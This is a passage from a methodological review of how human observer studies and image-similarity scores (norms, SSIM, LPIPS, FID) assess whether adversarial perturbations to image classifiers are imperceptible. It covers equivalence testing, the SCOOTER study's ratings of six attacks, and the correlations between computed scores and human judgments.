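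The study had no unaltered photographs for comparison, so the 77.3% rate for PGD images is hard to interpret. It would indicate visible damage if workers call 95% of ordinary ImageNet photographs natural, but little or none if they call only 78% natural. The two attacks' rates are similar enough to support Duan and colleagues' conclusion that their attack is as stealthy as PGD at 16/255. But that makes their attack stealthy only if PGD at 16/255 is stealthy, and Dutta and Zhang's participants spotted it in nearly every pair.

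Text attacks raise the same questions, although anyone who has the original can see that a word has changed. *How do humans perceive adversarial text?* (Dyrmishi, Ghamizi and Cordy, 2023) lists 16 earlier papers, of which three used no human raters and nine used between two and ten. Its own 378 participants read film and business reviews, some of them altered by nine attacks that replace words. Participants judged whether each review was positive or negative and whether a computer had altered it. They labelled 71.86% of the altered reviews correctly, compared with 88.78% of the originals, and for two of the attacks they labelled 55.4% correctly, which is close to chance. They also said that a computer had altered 60.3% of the altered reviews. Unlike the digit study, this one measured separately whether the changes preserved the label and whether readers suspected them.

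### Why the same budget gives such different rates

Taken at face value, the results of these studies disagree widely about the same budgets:

| Study | What observers saw | Result at 8/255 | Result at 16/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Redgrave and Czajka | Single bird photographs, each in five versions | Over 80% flagged | Not tested |
| Xu and colleagues | Pairs of face photographs | 60.8% correct | 88.3% correct |
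| Zhao and colleagues | Single images, half of them altered | 27.4% flagged | 42% flagged |
| Dutta and Zhang | Pairs of images, one with a PGD patch | Not tested | 94.5% correct |
| Duan and colleagues | Single images, with PGD applied to the main object | Not tested | 22.7% called unnatural |

Some of the spread comes from differences between the attacks, because a budget only sets the largest change allowed. *Examining the Human Perceptibility of Black-Box Adversarial Attacks on Face Recognition* (2021) compares four attacks with the same limit of 16 steps. People's accuracy in telling altered faces from unaltered ones ranged from 55% to 95%. The most visible attack had an average magnitude of 11.6, while the others averaged between 4.4 and 5.8.

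The face-recognition study probably exaggerates the differences between attacks, because it scored the majority answer of 11 workers for each image. If each worker is right 60% of the time and they answer independently, the majority will be right about 75% of the time. Assuming independence again and ignoring the "could not tell" option, majority scores of 55% and 95% would correspond to individual scores of only about 52% and 73%.

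**Image content and size.** In the study by Göpfert and colleagues, participants saw the same 80 photographs under both attacks and missed far more of the changes in busy regions, which shows how much the position of the changes matters. Portraits contain a lot of smooth skin, which may be one reason Xu and colleagues' volunteers scored so high. The enlarged and shrunken pictures in the study by Liu and colleagues suggest that an image's size on the screen matters too. An image's size in pixels doesn't determine its size on the screen, because a 224-pixel photograph can look small on one screen and large on another.

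**Reference images.** Xu and colleagues showed volunteers the original beside the perturbed image, while Zhao and colleagues' participants judged each image alone. This difference probably explains part of the gap between 88.3% and 42%, but the two studies also used different attacks, photographs and questions. Redgrave and Czajka's setup was in between, because participants saw other versions of the same picture but not side by side.

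**Instructions.** *Image Scaling Attack Simulation* (2024) studies a different kind of attack, which hides one picture inside another so that the hidden picture appears when software resizes the file. Fewer than 10% of participants noticed anything wrong at first, although every photograph they saw contained an exaggerated version of the attack. Among those who then looked for it, people who had just learned of the attack caught more altered images than those who already knew about it, but also raised more false alarms. Instructions can therefore change both what people look for and how readily they call an image altered.

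Examples can have a similar effect. The face-recognition study began by showing workers a face altered by up to 50 steps, about three times the limit of 16 in the comparison. After seeing that, workers may think a fainter pattern looks clean. Redgrave and Czajka reduced this risk by including an example at 1/255. Duan and colleagues asked only about naturalness, so a worker who noticed grain but thought it was just a poor photograph could still answer "natural".

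Altered images made up 50% of those shown in Zhao and colleagues' first study, 80% in Redgrave and Czajka's, and 100% in Duan and colleagues'. People flag images more readily when they expect more of them to be altered, whether or not the researchers tell them the true share. Detection rates can therefore differ between groups with the same eyesight.

**Answer options.** In a forced choice, a person with only a faint suspicion still has to choose one of the images. Some studies also let them answer "the same", "both look clean" or "could not tell", which lowers the number of correct answers without making the perturbation harder to see. The 4.2% from Dutta and Zhang and the 35% from Xu and colleagues therefore can't be compared with each other, or with results from a forced choice in which chance is 50%.

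The studies differ in so many ways that nobody can work out from the table how much each difference contributed. Finding out would take an experiment that varied one condition at a time with the same images.

### A checklist of faults

| Fault | Sign in the paper | Effect on the result |
|---|---|---|
| No false alarm rate | Every single image is altered, or a "same or different" task has no identical pairs | Nobody can separate eyesight from readiness to answer "altered" |
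| False alarm rate ignored | The results include accuracy on originals, but the conclusion cites only the share of altered images flagged | Caution looks like poor eyesight |
| Wrong chance level | The paper divides 100% by the number of options, although one option is never correct | Partial detection can look like guessing |
| Catch-all answer | Observers can choose "both look clean" or "could not tell", and the paper doesn't break down the wrong answers | Noticed differences count as missed |
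| Different question | Observers named the object or judged naturalness, but the conclusion is about what they can perceive | The evidence supports a weaker claim |
| Half used as the threshold | In a yes-or-no task, the paper compares the detection rate with 50% instead of the false alarm rate | A change that many people see can pass as invisible |
| Fixed number of picks | Observers had to select a set number of images | The rates rank the attacks but don't measure visibility |
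| Obvious rival or example | Observers also saw an attack that nearly everyone spots, or a heavily altered example | Fainter changes may look clean by comparison |
| Repeated pictures | The same observer judged several versions of one picture | Memory serves as a reference image |
| Majority votes | Several people judged each image, but the paper reports one verdict per image | Scores move away from 50%, in either direction |

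## Testing for the absence of a visible difference

Some observer studies find no statistically significant difference between people's answers and guessing, and conclude that people can't see the perturbation. This conclusion doesn't follow, and a small study is more likely to reach it than a large one.

Suppose observers in a two-way forced choice pick the altered image 60% of the time. After 50 trials, they have 30 correct answers, which gives a p-value of 0.20, and the researchers report no significant difference from chance. After 500 trials, they have 300 correct answers and the p-value is below 0.0001, although the perturbation is equally visible in both cases.

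The p-value is the probability of a result at least as far from chance as the one observed, if people were only guessing. A low value is evidence that they weren't. A high value means that the data are compatible with guessing, but they may be just as compatible with people seeing many of the changes. *Beyond “Non-Significant” Results* (Tomek, Caldwell and Eisner, 2026) describes taking a high p-value to mean "no difference" as one of the most widespread mistakes in the scientific literature. *Equivalence Tests* (Lakens, 2017) makes the same complaint.

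*An h-space Based Adversarial Attack for Protection Against Few-shot Personalization* mistakenly treats a score close to its supposed chance level as proof that people can't tell face photographs apart at 4/255. It also cites the low standard deviation of its visibility score, 0.25, as a sign of consensus that "no difference could be spotted". But a low standard deviation only shows that the volunteers performed alike, which would also have happened if each of them had seen a third of the perturbations.

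### Two one-sided tests

To support a claim of invisibility, researchers need an equivalence test, usually two one-sided tests (TOST). They start from the assumption that the difference is at least as large as a margin they fixed in advance, and must use the data to reject it.

Suppose people rate how real each image looks on a five-point scale, and the researchers decide that a gap of up to 0.2 points between the average ratings of real and altered images is too small to matter. One test then asks whether the data rule out a gap of +0.2 or more, and the other whether they rule out a gap of −0.2 or less:

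z(upper) = (gap − 0.2) / SE  z(lower) = (gap + 0.2) / SE

SE is the standard error, which measures how much the gap would typically vary if the researchers repeated the study with new people and images. The study shows equivalence only if both tests give a p-value below 0.05, which is the same as requiring the 90% confidence interval for the gap to lie within the margin. Pharmacologists use this rule to decide whether two versions of a drug are interchangeable. According to Tomek and colleagues, the 90% interval for the ratio between the two versions has to lie between 0.80 and 1.25.

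Now suppose two studies both find that real images score 0.1 points higher than altered ones, but one study is twice as precise as the other:

| | SE = 0.05 | SE = 0.10 |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary test for any difference | p = 0.046 | p = 0.32 |
| Test against a gap of +0.2 or more | z = −2.0, p = 0.023 | z = −1.0, p = 0.16 |
| Test against a gap of −0.2 or less | z = 6.0, p < 0.001 | z = 3.0, p = 0.001 |
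| 90% confidence interval | 0.02 to 0.18 | −0.06 to 0.26 |
| Gap shown to lie within ±0.2? | Yes | No |

The ordinary test favours the wrong study when the question is whether a change is invisible. It finds no significant difference in the imprecise study, which can't rule out a gap of 0.25, but finds one in the precise study, which can rule it out. The precise study's results are consistent because altered images look slightly less real on average, but by less than the margin. Tomek and colleagues recommend reporting both kinds of test so that readers can recognise this case.

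Even a perfect attack can fail this test if the study is too imprecise. If people rated altered images exactly like real ones, a study with a standard error of 0.05 would confirm equivalence about 98% of the time, but one with a standard error of 0.10 would do so only about 28% of the time. Above 0.12, no attack could pass, because the 90% interval would be wider than the range from −0.2 to +0.2.

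Failing an equivalence test is therefore not evidence that a change is visible. The imprecise study in the example is inconclusive. To show that the gap is larger than the margin, researchers need a confidence interval that lies entirely beyond the margin. *Equivalence Testing and Interval Hypotheses*, a chapter of Lakens's online textbook, calls this a minimum-effect test.

Careless participants are a bigger threat to an equivalence test than to an ordinary one. Random answers shrink the gap between responses to real and altered images, which makes a difference harder to detect but equivalence easier to show. If everyone clicked "unsure" for every image, the gap would be zero and the attack would look perfectly imperceptible. An equivalence study therefore has to show that its participants were paying attention.

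### How SCOOTER works

Fazlija and colleagues built SCOOTER around this test. To count as "Δ-imperceptible", an attack's images must keep their labels and also satisfy this condition on the average ratings, with Δ set to 0.2:

−Δ ≤ μ(real) − μ(altered) ≤ Δ

The participants only rated how real the images looked, so the experiments don't test whether the labels stayed the same.

*How Real Is Real?* (Fazlija, Orlov and colleagues, 2024) had earlier proposed a slider from −100 to +100 and at least 600 participants per attack, plus 90 in reserve, because nobody knew how large a difference to expect. The team later switched to a five-point scale and found that the average ratings were stable enough with far fewer participants.

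Participants were recruited through Prolific, a website for paid studies. They had to be fluent in English, use a desktop or laptop computer and say that they weren't colour-blind. The team also tested their colour vision, since people who can't see a colour shift would make a recolouring attack seem stealthier than it is. The test used five images of coloured dots, like those opticians use, four of which contained a hidden digit. A single mistake ended the session. Across the six main experiments, 104 people failed. Some probably failed through inattention, since many never chose the option "I don't see a digit".

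Those who passed read an explanation of what counts as a modified image, such as one with a filter, odd colours, added noise or unusually sharp edges. They also read that real indoor photographs can look yellowish. They then saw six pairs of images and had to pick the modified one in at least five. Someone guessing would pass about one time in nine. The team made the modifications by hand in a photo editor so that people wouldn't learn to recognise a particular attack from the check.

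This comprehension check removed 117 people, which probably left a group that was better than average at spotting edits. Fazlija and colleagues checked this in one experiment by adding back seven people who had picked only four of the six correctly, and the average gap between real and altered images fell from 2.59 points to 2.54. These figures imply an average gap of about 2.1 points for the seven alone, so they were noticeably worse at the task but still saw most of what the others saw.

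Each participant rated 106 images, one at a time. Fifty were real photographs, 50 came from a single attack, and six were attention checks. The scale ran from −2 ("definitely modified") through 0 ("unsure") to +2 ("definitely real"). The software drew the images at random for each participant, who might see both versions of the same picture. Participants knew that accurate ratings would improve their place on a leaderboard.

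Three of the attention checks were badly corrupted photographs, which an attentive person should rate as modified. The other three were images with a written instruction on them to choose a particular answer. Twenty-five people failed two or more of the six checks and were excluded.

The final data came from 346 participants, who gave 17,300 ratings of real images and 17,300 of altered ones. Their median age was 29, and South African was the most common nationality.

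**Analysis.** Ratings from one person tend to resemble each other, because some people are more suspicious than others. Ratings of one image do too, since some photographs look odd to everyone. Fazlija and colleagues therefore fitted a linear mixed-effects model, which in a simple form is

rating = average for real images − gap (if the image is altered) + the person's leniency + the image's own effect + random error

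The model estimates the gap and a standard error that allows for this resemblance, and the equivalence test uses both. Treating every rating as independent would have made the standard error far too small, and an attack could have passed or failed on evidence much weaker than it seemed.

### The ratings of six attacks

Three of the attacks change colours. SemAdv shifts the hue and saturation of the whole picture, cAdv is the colour attack of Bhattad and colleagues, and Natural Color Fool recolours separate regions with colours from a large set of real scenes. The other three use diffusion models, which are image generators that turn noise into a picture step by step. DiffAttack steers this process with a signal based on PGD. AdvPP searches for images that fool the classifier while staying close to the original in meaning. ACA alters a compressed representation of the picture and generates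 a new picture from it.

Every attack tried to fool the same classifier with the same 2,966 ImageNet photographs, and people rated only images that had succeeded.

| Attack | Participants | Share of images that fooled the classifier | Mean rating, altered | Mean rating, real | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SemAdv | 74 | 14.2% | −1.06 | 0.92 | 2.0 |
| cAdv | 61 | 30.8% | −1.67 | 0.92 | 2.6 |
| Natural Color Fool | 61 | 92.2% | −1.69 | 1.03 | 2.7 |
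| DiffAttack | 50 | 45.2% | −1.39 | 1.00 | 2.4 |
| AdvPP | 50 | 8.1% | −0.52 | 0.59 | 1.1 |
| ACA | 50 | 42.8% | −1.16 | 0.72 | 1.9 |

None of the six passed. AdvPP came closest, and its gap of 1.1 points is still more than five times the margin.

Fazlija and colleagues take the failed equivalence tests as significant evidence that real images looked more real than adversarial ones by more than the margin. A failed test can't show that by itself, for the reason given in Lakens's chapter, but their p-values do support the conclusion. For each of the six attacks, the test against a gap of +0.2 or more gave a p-value that rounds to 1.000. Reversing the direction of a one-sided test turns p into 1 − p, so a minimum-effect test would give a p-value below 0.001 for each attack.

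The results only partly supported the team's expectation that more sophisticated attacks would be harder to see. AdvPP did best, but SemAdv, the simplest attack and one of the oldest, had a smaller gap than DiffAttack. The attacks also left different traces. DiffAttack often made textures unnaturally smooth or garbled any writing in the picture, while AdvPP sharpened edges and deformed parts of the background. ACA produced essentially new pictures that only vaguely resembled the originals, and it often drew the main object abstractly. Testing whether people still gave the images their original labels would have been useful, particularly for ACA.

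#### Better fakes made real photographs look worse

Real photographs, drawn from the same collection each time, scored between 0.92 and 1.03 in four of the experiments, but only 0.72 alongside ACA's images and 0.59 alongside AdvPP's. People seem to have become less sure of all the images when the fakes were harder to spot. They also took over eight seconds per image instead of about six.

The average rating of altered images is therefore a poor basis for comparing attacks. SemAdv beats ACA on that measure, −1.06 against −1.16, but ACA is slightly ahead on the gap. Fazlija and colleagues regard the two as comparable, which seems fair, since different people judged them.

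A weakness of the gap is that it depends on people's confidence as well as their ability to see the alterations. Someone who sorts every image correctly but only ever answers "probably" produces a gap of 2 points, while an equally accurate person who answers "definitely" produces a gap of 4. If a good attack makes people hesitant, the gap shrinks even if they sort the images just as accurately. Also reporting how often people chose the correct half of the scale would separate accuracy from confidence.

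### Where the margin of 0.2 comes from

Researchers have to choose how small a difference is too small to matter, because no statistical method determines it. Tomek and colleagues write that the choice depends on the context and on the consequences of acting on the result. In an example from Lakens's chapter, the threshold comes from what people can perceive. Researchers measured the facial skin of 22 women and found that it became redder during the fertile phase of their cycle. The increase was smaller than the just-noticeable difference for skin redness, so men couldn't have seen it, which counts against the theory that the redness was a signal to them.

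The margin in SCOOTER was chosen differently. Fazlija and colleagues drew 50 million random groups of 50 participants from each of their first three experiments and calculated each group's average rating of the real photographs. In the SemAdv experiment, the overall average was 0.92 and the group averages ranged from 0.75 to 1.11, so every group was within 0.2 of the overall average. The team adopted 0.2 as the margin to allow for "typical fluctuations".

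That range measures how much an average rating depends on who is in the group. It has no clear connection to how large a gap an inspector would notice or an attacker should worry about. Less precise ratings also make the margin easier to meet, because more disagreement among participants widens the range.

The fluctuations are also not typical, since the group averages had a standard deviation of only 0.036. The extremes reached 0.19 because there were 50 million groups. With 1,000 groups, the most extreme would probably have been about 0.12 from the overall average, and the same reasoning would have produced a much stricter margin. However, each group contained 50 of the same 74 people, so the averages varied less than they would have across groups of 50 new participants.

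Still, a margin of 0.2 is defensible. Across the six experiments, the ratings had a standard deviation of 1.30 for real images and 1.17 for altered ones. If we treat the ratings as a rough measure of people's impressions, a gap of 0.2 corresponds to a d′ of about 0.16, or 55% correct in a two-way forced choice. AdvPP's gap corresponds to a d′ of about 0.9, or 74% correct. A margin two or three times as wide would not have changed the verdict on any of the six attacks, so the doubts about where the margin came from matter mainly for future attacks that come close to passing.

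A perceptual margin would need a separate measurement. Lakens's chapter describes a study in which people rated their mood twice, several days apart, and also said whether it had changed. Among those who said it had changed "a little", the ratings shifted by an average of 0.26 to 0.28 points on a five-point scale. That figure doesn't apply to images, but researchers could adapt the method. They could take edits that people can only just detect when the edited image is beside the original, measure how much these edits lower the ratings of images shown alone, and use that drop as the margin.

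### What an average can hide

An attack could pass the test and still produce some images that anyone would spot. Suppose 95% of an attack's images look exactly like real photographs and get the same average rating, 0.9, while the other 5% are so badly damaged that everyone rates them −2. The attack's overall average would be only about 0.15 lower than that of real photographs, so in a large enough study it would pass as imperceptible despite the damaged images. If the attack also made some pictures look cleaner than real ones, their higher ratings would let it pass with even more damaged images.

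The same ambiguity affects attacks that fail. AdvPP's gap of 1.1 could mean that nearly all its images look somewhat suspicious, or that about 43% are plainly fake and the rest are indistinguishable from real photographs. In the second case, an attacker could discard the obvious fakes.

The ratings that Fazlija and colleagues released for each image can help settle this. AdvPP fooled the classifier with only 241 images, so each has about ten ratings on average. That is enough to tell whether there is a large group of convincing fakes, but not to be sure about any single image. Natural Color Fool has 1,839 rated images and fewer than two ratings for each. A future study could add a second requirement, for example that no more than 1% of an attack's images have an average rating below −1.

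### The choice of classifier

All the attacks had to fool an adversarially trained ResNet-50, which may have required larger changes to the images. If so, the ratings overstate how visible the same attacks are in the papers that introduced them, most of which attacked ordinary classifiers.

Fazlija and colleagues chose the robust model because they wanted a demanding test and changes that exceed the usual norm limits. Those are good reasons for testing whether an attack can both be invisible and beat a strong defence, but they don't show that the attacks would also be visible against an ordinary classifier.

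The revised version of the paper gives two further replies. In one, Fazlija and colleagues ran the altered images through four ordinary classifiers and counted how many each image fooled. For all six attacks, this count correlated only weakly with how people thought the image looked (between −0.16 and 0.08). They conclude that the visibility of an attack's changes is not an artefact of the model it was aimed at.

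Every image in this check was made to fool the robust model, so the correlations can only show whether the images that also fool other models are easier to see. To learn how an attack's images would look if it had to fool only an ordinary ResNet-50 and could stop sooner, the team would have needed to generate new images against that model and have people rate them, which it decided against because of the cost.

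The other reply, a seventh study, comes closer. It tested GA-DMI-FSA, an attack that makes its images on a group of other models, without access to the robust one, and tries to use the smallest change that works on a separate set of models. Only 108 of the 2,966 images (3.6%) fooled the robust ResNet-50. Fifty people rated these at −0.52 on average, compared with 0.49 for real photographs. The gap of 1.0 is about the same as AdvPP's.

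This is some evidence that images can be visibly altered even when an attack doesn't adjust them to a robust model. But the participants saw only the 108 images that fooled that model, and those may well have been the most heavily altered. Ratings of the other 2,858 images, or of those that fooled an ordinary classifier, would have tested the objection better.

The seventh study was also too imprecise for any attack to pass the equivalence test. Its two published p-values, 1.9 × 10⁻⁷ and 0.99985, imply a standard error of about 0.21, well above the limit of 0.12, so the test would have failed even if people had rated the altered images exactly like the real ones. The small number of images may be part of the reason. As with the main experiments, reversing the test shows that the gap exceeds 0.2, with a p-value of 0.00015, so the conclusion about this attack still holds. But anyone using the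 same design to show that a better attack is invisible should first check that it has enough participants and images for an invisible attack to pass.

### Which claims the result bears on

Participants in SCOOTER saw each image without its original, so the ratings bear on claim (b), not claim (a). They had just learned what modifications look like, and half of the images they saw were altered. People who come across an altered image while browsing might not suspect anything. SCOOTER also removed photographs with watermarks, filters or borders from the real set, so altered images may have stood out more than in an ordinary collection.

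Fazlija and colleagues tested seven unrestricted attacks, but none limited to a small perturbation such as 1/255 or 4/255. Such an attack might do much better on the same test, because faint noise has little in common with recolouring a wall or regenerating a background. The ratings are therefore good evidence against the claim that these seven attacks are imperceptible, but no evidence either way about small norm-bounded perturbations.

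## Checking image-distance scores and AI judges against human observers

Each of the studies that Fazlija and colleagues ran cost about £215, and many papers avoid the expense by reporting a computed score instead. Besides ℓp norms, the usual scores are these:

- PSNR (peak signal-to-noise ratio) expresses the mean squared error in decibels, as 10 log₁₀(255²/MSE), so a higher value means a smaller change.
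- SSIM (structural similarity) compares the brightness, contrast and local pattern of matching patches in two images, and equals 1 if the images are identical.
- LPIPS (learned perceptual image patch similarity) feeds both images to a neural network and measures how far apart the network's internal responses are.
- FID (Fréchet inception distance) also uses a network's responses, but compares the overall statistics of two collections of images instead of an image with its original.

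People can see a change even when an image has a high similarity score. In tests by Liu and colleagues, FGSM images at 8/255 had an average SSIM of 0.928, where 1 is a perfect score. Their students flagged noise-based evasion attacks, the group that includes FGSM, 62% of the time when they saw the images beside the originals.

### Sen's test of the norms

If a norm measured visibility, all just-noticeable versions of a photograph would lie at the same distance from the original, whatever kind of change produced them. Researchers can test this without knowing that distance by looking for two just-noticeable versions at clearly different distances, which would show that the norm doesn't measure visibility.

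Sen and colleagues checked image-distance scores against human observers using photographs of a panda, a macaw and a cat. Through Amazon Mechanical Turk, they hired 68 people, who used the arrow keys to strengthen a change step by step until they could just notice it. Each photograph had ten kinds of change: eight simple ones, such as a recoloured rectangle or scattered dots, and the patterns from FGSM and PGD. In four extra trials, the picture suddenly became very noisy at step 20. The team excluded anyone who stopped before step 18 or after step 22 in any of these trials, leaving 42 people.

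The cat photograph shows how ℓ∞ fails. When every value in a central rectangle of 8 by 12 pixels was shifted by the same amount, the median participant noticed the change at 35 brightness steps. With a rectangle of 101 by 101 pixels, the median was 12 steps. At 20 steps, both changes have the same ℓ∞ distance, but a typical participant would miss the small rectangle and see the large one.

One comparison also rules out all the other norms. If a change moves s pixel values by a steps each, its ℓp norm is a × s^(1/p). If any such norm predicted what people notice, two changes to the same number of values would become noticeable at the same a. Sen and colleagues altered 288 red values in the cat photograph. People noticed the change at a median of 62 steps when the values were scattered at random, but at 37 when they were around the cat's eyes. Colour also made a difference on the panda, where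 scattered changes to 288 red values became noticeable at 57.5 steps, but changes to all three colours of 96 scattered pixels, also 288 values, became noticeable at 31.

Participants decided for themselves what counted as noticeable, but this matters less than usual because the same people judged both changes, so a cautious person would have pressed the key for longer in both cases. A more important limitation is that attacks don't usually produce flat rectangles or red dots around the eyes. The experiment shows that a norm doesn't measure visibility in general, but it might still rank similar noise patterns fairly well.

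SSIM failed the same test, and so did a distance based on the last hidden layer of Inception v3, an image classifier. The median distance was 13.6 for just-noticeable versions of the macaw made with PGD and 1.8 for those with scattered red dots. This gap is unsurprising because Sen and colleagues had used PGD to fool the same network, and a pattern designed to change a network's output will also change its internal responses a lot. Of all the measures they tried, the ℓ3 norm varied least across just-noticeable images, though it still varied a good deal.

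Sen and colleagues describe an earlier study by Sharif, Bauer and Reiter (2018) in which people sometimes put two altered thumbnails in different categories although both were the same ℓ0, ℓ2 or ℓ∞ distance from the original. Equal norms therefore don't guarantee claim (d), label preservation, either.

### Where ℓ2 does well

Norms seem to match human judgments better when all the changes are adversarial noise. In *Perceptual Evaluation of Adversarial Attacks for CNN-based Image Classification*, Fezza, Bakhti and colleagues (2019) applied six attacks at five strengths each to 12 ImageNet photographs, producing 360 altered images. In a laboratory with controlled lighting, 18 people viewed each altered image beside its original and rated the damage from 5 ("imperceptible") to 1 ("very annoying").

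The team then compared these ratings with 18 scores, using Spearman's rank correlation, among other measures. This correlation is 1 if two lists rank the images in the same order, −1 if the orders are reversed, and about 0 if they are unrelated. Ignoring the sign, the correlation was 0.645 for ℓ∞, 0.939 for SSIM and 0.958 for both ℓ2 and PSNR. Only MAD, a model of human vision, had a higher correlation, at 0.973.

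Fezza and colleagues conclude that norms are unsuitable and that image-quality scores should replace them. Their data support this for ℓ∞ but hardly for ℓ2. ℓ2 and PSNR tied because, for images of the same size, PSNR is just ℓ2 on a different scale. PSNR did have a higher linear correlation with the ratings (0.962 against 0.914), but only because the curve the team fitted to each score suited PSNR better.

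The correlations are also high in large part because the damage varied so widely. The strongest FGSM setting was 200 times the weakest, and the ratings covered the whole scale. Almost any score that rises with the amount of noise will rank a ruined picture below a clean one. But a claim of invisibility depends on the difference between a rating of 5 and a rating of 4 ("perceptible, but not annoying"), and a high correlation over the whole scale is weak evidence that a score can separate those two.

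### LPIPS and seven attacks

The best evidence for a computed score comes from Laidlaw, Singla and Feizi (2020), in *Perceptual Adversarial Robustness*. They wanted to train classifiers against every imperceptible change. A person couldn't judge the images during training, so they used LPIPS instead and then checked it against human observers.

Workers on Mechanical Turk saw a photograph and its altered version in random order, each for one second, with a quarter-second blank screen between them. They then said whether the two were the same or different. They gave about 14,000 answers on 2,800 pairs. They also saw some identical pairs and called 4.1% of them different.

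Five of the seven attacks don't use LPIPS. Two of them limit the perturbation's ℓ∞ or ℓ2 norm, and the other three alter the image's JPEG compression data, warp the image slightly (StAdv) or change its colours (ReColorAdv). The remaining two attacks, PPGD and LPA, are new and search for an image the classifier gets wrong while keeping LPIPS below a limit. The team ran each attack at three bounds. Each table cell gives the share of pairs that people called different, then how often the attack fooled a classifier trained to resist it.

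| Attack | Small bound | Medium bound | Large bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ∞ (2, 4 and 8 steps) | 7% / 30.4% | 11% / 44.3% | 39% / 55.7% |
| ℓ2 | 8% / 40.6% | 12% / 59.0% | 51% / 88.5% |
| JPEG | 6% / 19.5% | 16% / 25.2% | 51% / 44.0% |
| StAdv | 8% / 28.1% | 17% / 34.7% | 37% / 55.4% |
| ReColorAdv | 14% / 14.8% | 42% / 30.8% | 75% / 71.1% |
| PPGD | 7% / 47.9% | 9% / 68.6% | 25% / 91.8% |
| LPA | 14% / 76.5% | 27% / 98.4% | 45% / 100% |

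With a false alarm rate of 4.1%, the simple formula gives a d′ for the ℓ∞ attack of 0.26 at 2/255, 0.51 at 4/255 and 1.46 at 8/255. This formula understates d′ when people compare two images, as it did for the side-by-side results from Liu and colleagues. The task was also hard because the workers had one second per picture and never saw both at once.

Laidlaw and colleagues write that LPA cut the accuracy of their most robust classifier to 2.4% "while remaining imperceptible". That result comes from the medium bound, where people noticed the change in 27% of pairs, over six times the false alarm rate, so the images fail claim (a).

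#### The correlation of 0.94

For each attack and bound, the team compared the average LPIPS distance with the share of pairs that people called different. The correlation was 0.94 when LPIPS used AlexNet's internal responses and slightly lower when it used a ResNet-50's. Even with a randomly weighted network, LPIPS correlated better with people's answers than ℓ2 did. This advantage matters because the seven attacks alter images in very different ways, and Sen's experiment shows that norms do badly when the kind of change varies.

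But the correlation is between averages, so it doesn't show how well LPIPS works for a single image. Suppose that, at each bound, half the images have changes in smooth sky, where everyone sees them, and half have changes in foliage, where nobody does. If LPIPS gave both halves the same distance, it could still predict the average for each bound perfectly, but it would be useless for predicting which images would get past an inspector.

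An LPIPS value also depends on the network used to compute it. Laidlaw and colleagues found that distances from AlexNet tended to be about twice those from a ResNet-50, so a limit of 0.5 is hard to interpret unless the paper names the network. They also left out the LPIPS weights fitted to human judgements, so their values aren't comparable with those from the weighted version.

#### Attack success against visibility

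Laidlaw and colleagues plotted how often each attack succeeded against how often people noticed it. Each attack has three points, one per bound, and attacks that succeed more often and are noticed less lie higher and further to the left. The plot allows comparison of attacks whose bounds can't be compared directly. At the small bound, people noticed LPA and ReColorAdv in 14% of pairs each, but LPA succeeded 76.5% of the time and ReColorAdv only 14.8%. Of the five attacks that don't use LPIPS, ℓ2 was the strongest relative to how often people noticed it.

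The heights in the plot depend on the defence as well as the attack, because each attack was tested on a classifier trained to resist it. ReColorAdv may do badly at the small bound because it is a weak attack or because training against it works well.

The plot is also more reliable than the labels "small", "medium" and "large". Laidlaw and colleagues describe bounds with the same label as similarly perceptible, but people noticed between 9% and 42% of the changes at the medium bounds. So when the paper compares a classifier's accuracy under different attacks at their medium bounds, some attacks are more visible than others.

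### Weaker correlations without the original

Liu and colleagues compared 24 scores with their students' detection rates for 23 attack settings. The rank correlation for LPIPS was 0.78 when students saw the original beside the altered image, 0.64 when they saw other clean images from the dataset, and 0.59 when they had no reference. In the side-by-side condition, ℓ2 did about as well as LPIPS, at 0.80. The detection rates aren't corrected for false alarms, but this matters less than usual because all the attacks in a condition share one false alarm rate, so subtracting it wouldn't change their order.

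A drop is to be expected when viewers don't have the original, because they can't see the difference that all these scores measure. The Nashville filter had the largest mean squared error of all the attacks, 4,225, yet students flagged it far less often without the original. Such a score is at best a substitute for an observer who can compare the image with its original, so it is relevant to claim (a) but much less relevant to claim (b), that people don't notice a change in the altered image alone.

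Among the noise-based attacks, LPIPS had a correlation of 0.81 with the detection rates of students who had seen clean examples, while ℓ∞ distance had a correlation of only 0.05. Six of the nine noise-based evasion attacks had the same budget and so almost the same ℓ∞ distance, which means ℓ∞ can't explain why people noticed some of them more than others. The size of the budget still affects visibility, since detection rose steeply from 4/255 to 8/255 in the results from Laidlaw and colleagues.

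#### Single images in SCOOTER

Ranking images from the same attack is the hardest test for a score. Fazlija and colleagues ran 15 scores, including PSNR, SSIM and LPIPS, on the images from their six main experiments and compared the results with each image's average human rating. TOPIQ, a newer score that uses a neural network, was the most consistent. Its rank correlation with the human ratings was 0.459 for SemAdv, 0.267 for DiffAttack and below 0.14 for the other four attacks, including a slightly negative value for cAdv.

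Some of this weakness comes from having few ratings per image, especially for Natural Color Fool, since no score can predict an average of one or two opinions well. But AdvPP had the most ratings per image, and TOPIQ, the best of the 15 scores for that attack, still reached only 0.097. People also rated the images without seeing the originals, which puts all 15 scores at a disadvantage.

The studies disagree less than their headline figures suggest, because they set the scores very different tasks:

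| Study | What the score had to rank | Did observers see the original? | Correlation, ignoring the sign |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fezza and colleagues | 360 images, from clean-looking to badly damaged | Yes | ℓ2: 0.96 |
| Laidlaw and colleagues | Averages for seven attacks at three bounds | Yes, for one second | LPIPS: 0.94 |
| Liu and colleagues | Averages for 23 attack settings | Yes | LPIPS: 0.78 |
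| Liu and colleagues | Averages for 23 attack settings | No | LPIPS: 0.59 |
| Fazlija and colleagues | Single images from one attack | No | TOPIQ: 0.06 to 0.46 |

If a paper justifies using a score on its own attack by citing the score's 0.9 correlation with human judgments, it should show that the correlation was measured on a similar task.

### Scores for whole collections

Papers on attacks that use image generators often report FID or a related score. Fazlija and colleagues calculated a version of FID that uses a newer network. It ranked Natural Color Fool best, with a distance of 147 from the real photographs, and AdvPP worst, with 1,865. People's ratings gave the opposite result, with the largest gap between real and altered images for Natural Color Fool and the smallest for AdvPP. Natural Color Fool still came first when the team combined eight scores into one ranking.

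The number of images probably explains much of the reversal, which Fazlija and colleagues take as evidence that computed scores don't match human perception. About 2,700 of Natural Color Fool's images fooled the classifier, but only 241 of AdvPP's did, and the team compared each set of successful images with all 2,966 real photographs. Distances of this kind tend to be larger for small sets, even if the images are perfect, and 241 images can't cover the variety of nearly 3,000. The six attacks' distances are quite closely related to the sizes of their sets. A fairer comparison would use sets of equal size that contain the same subjects.

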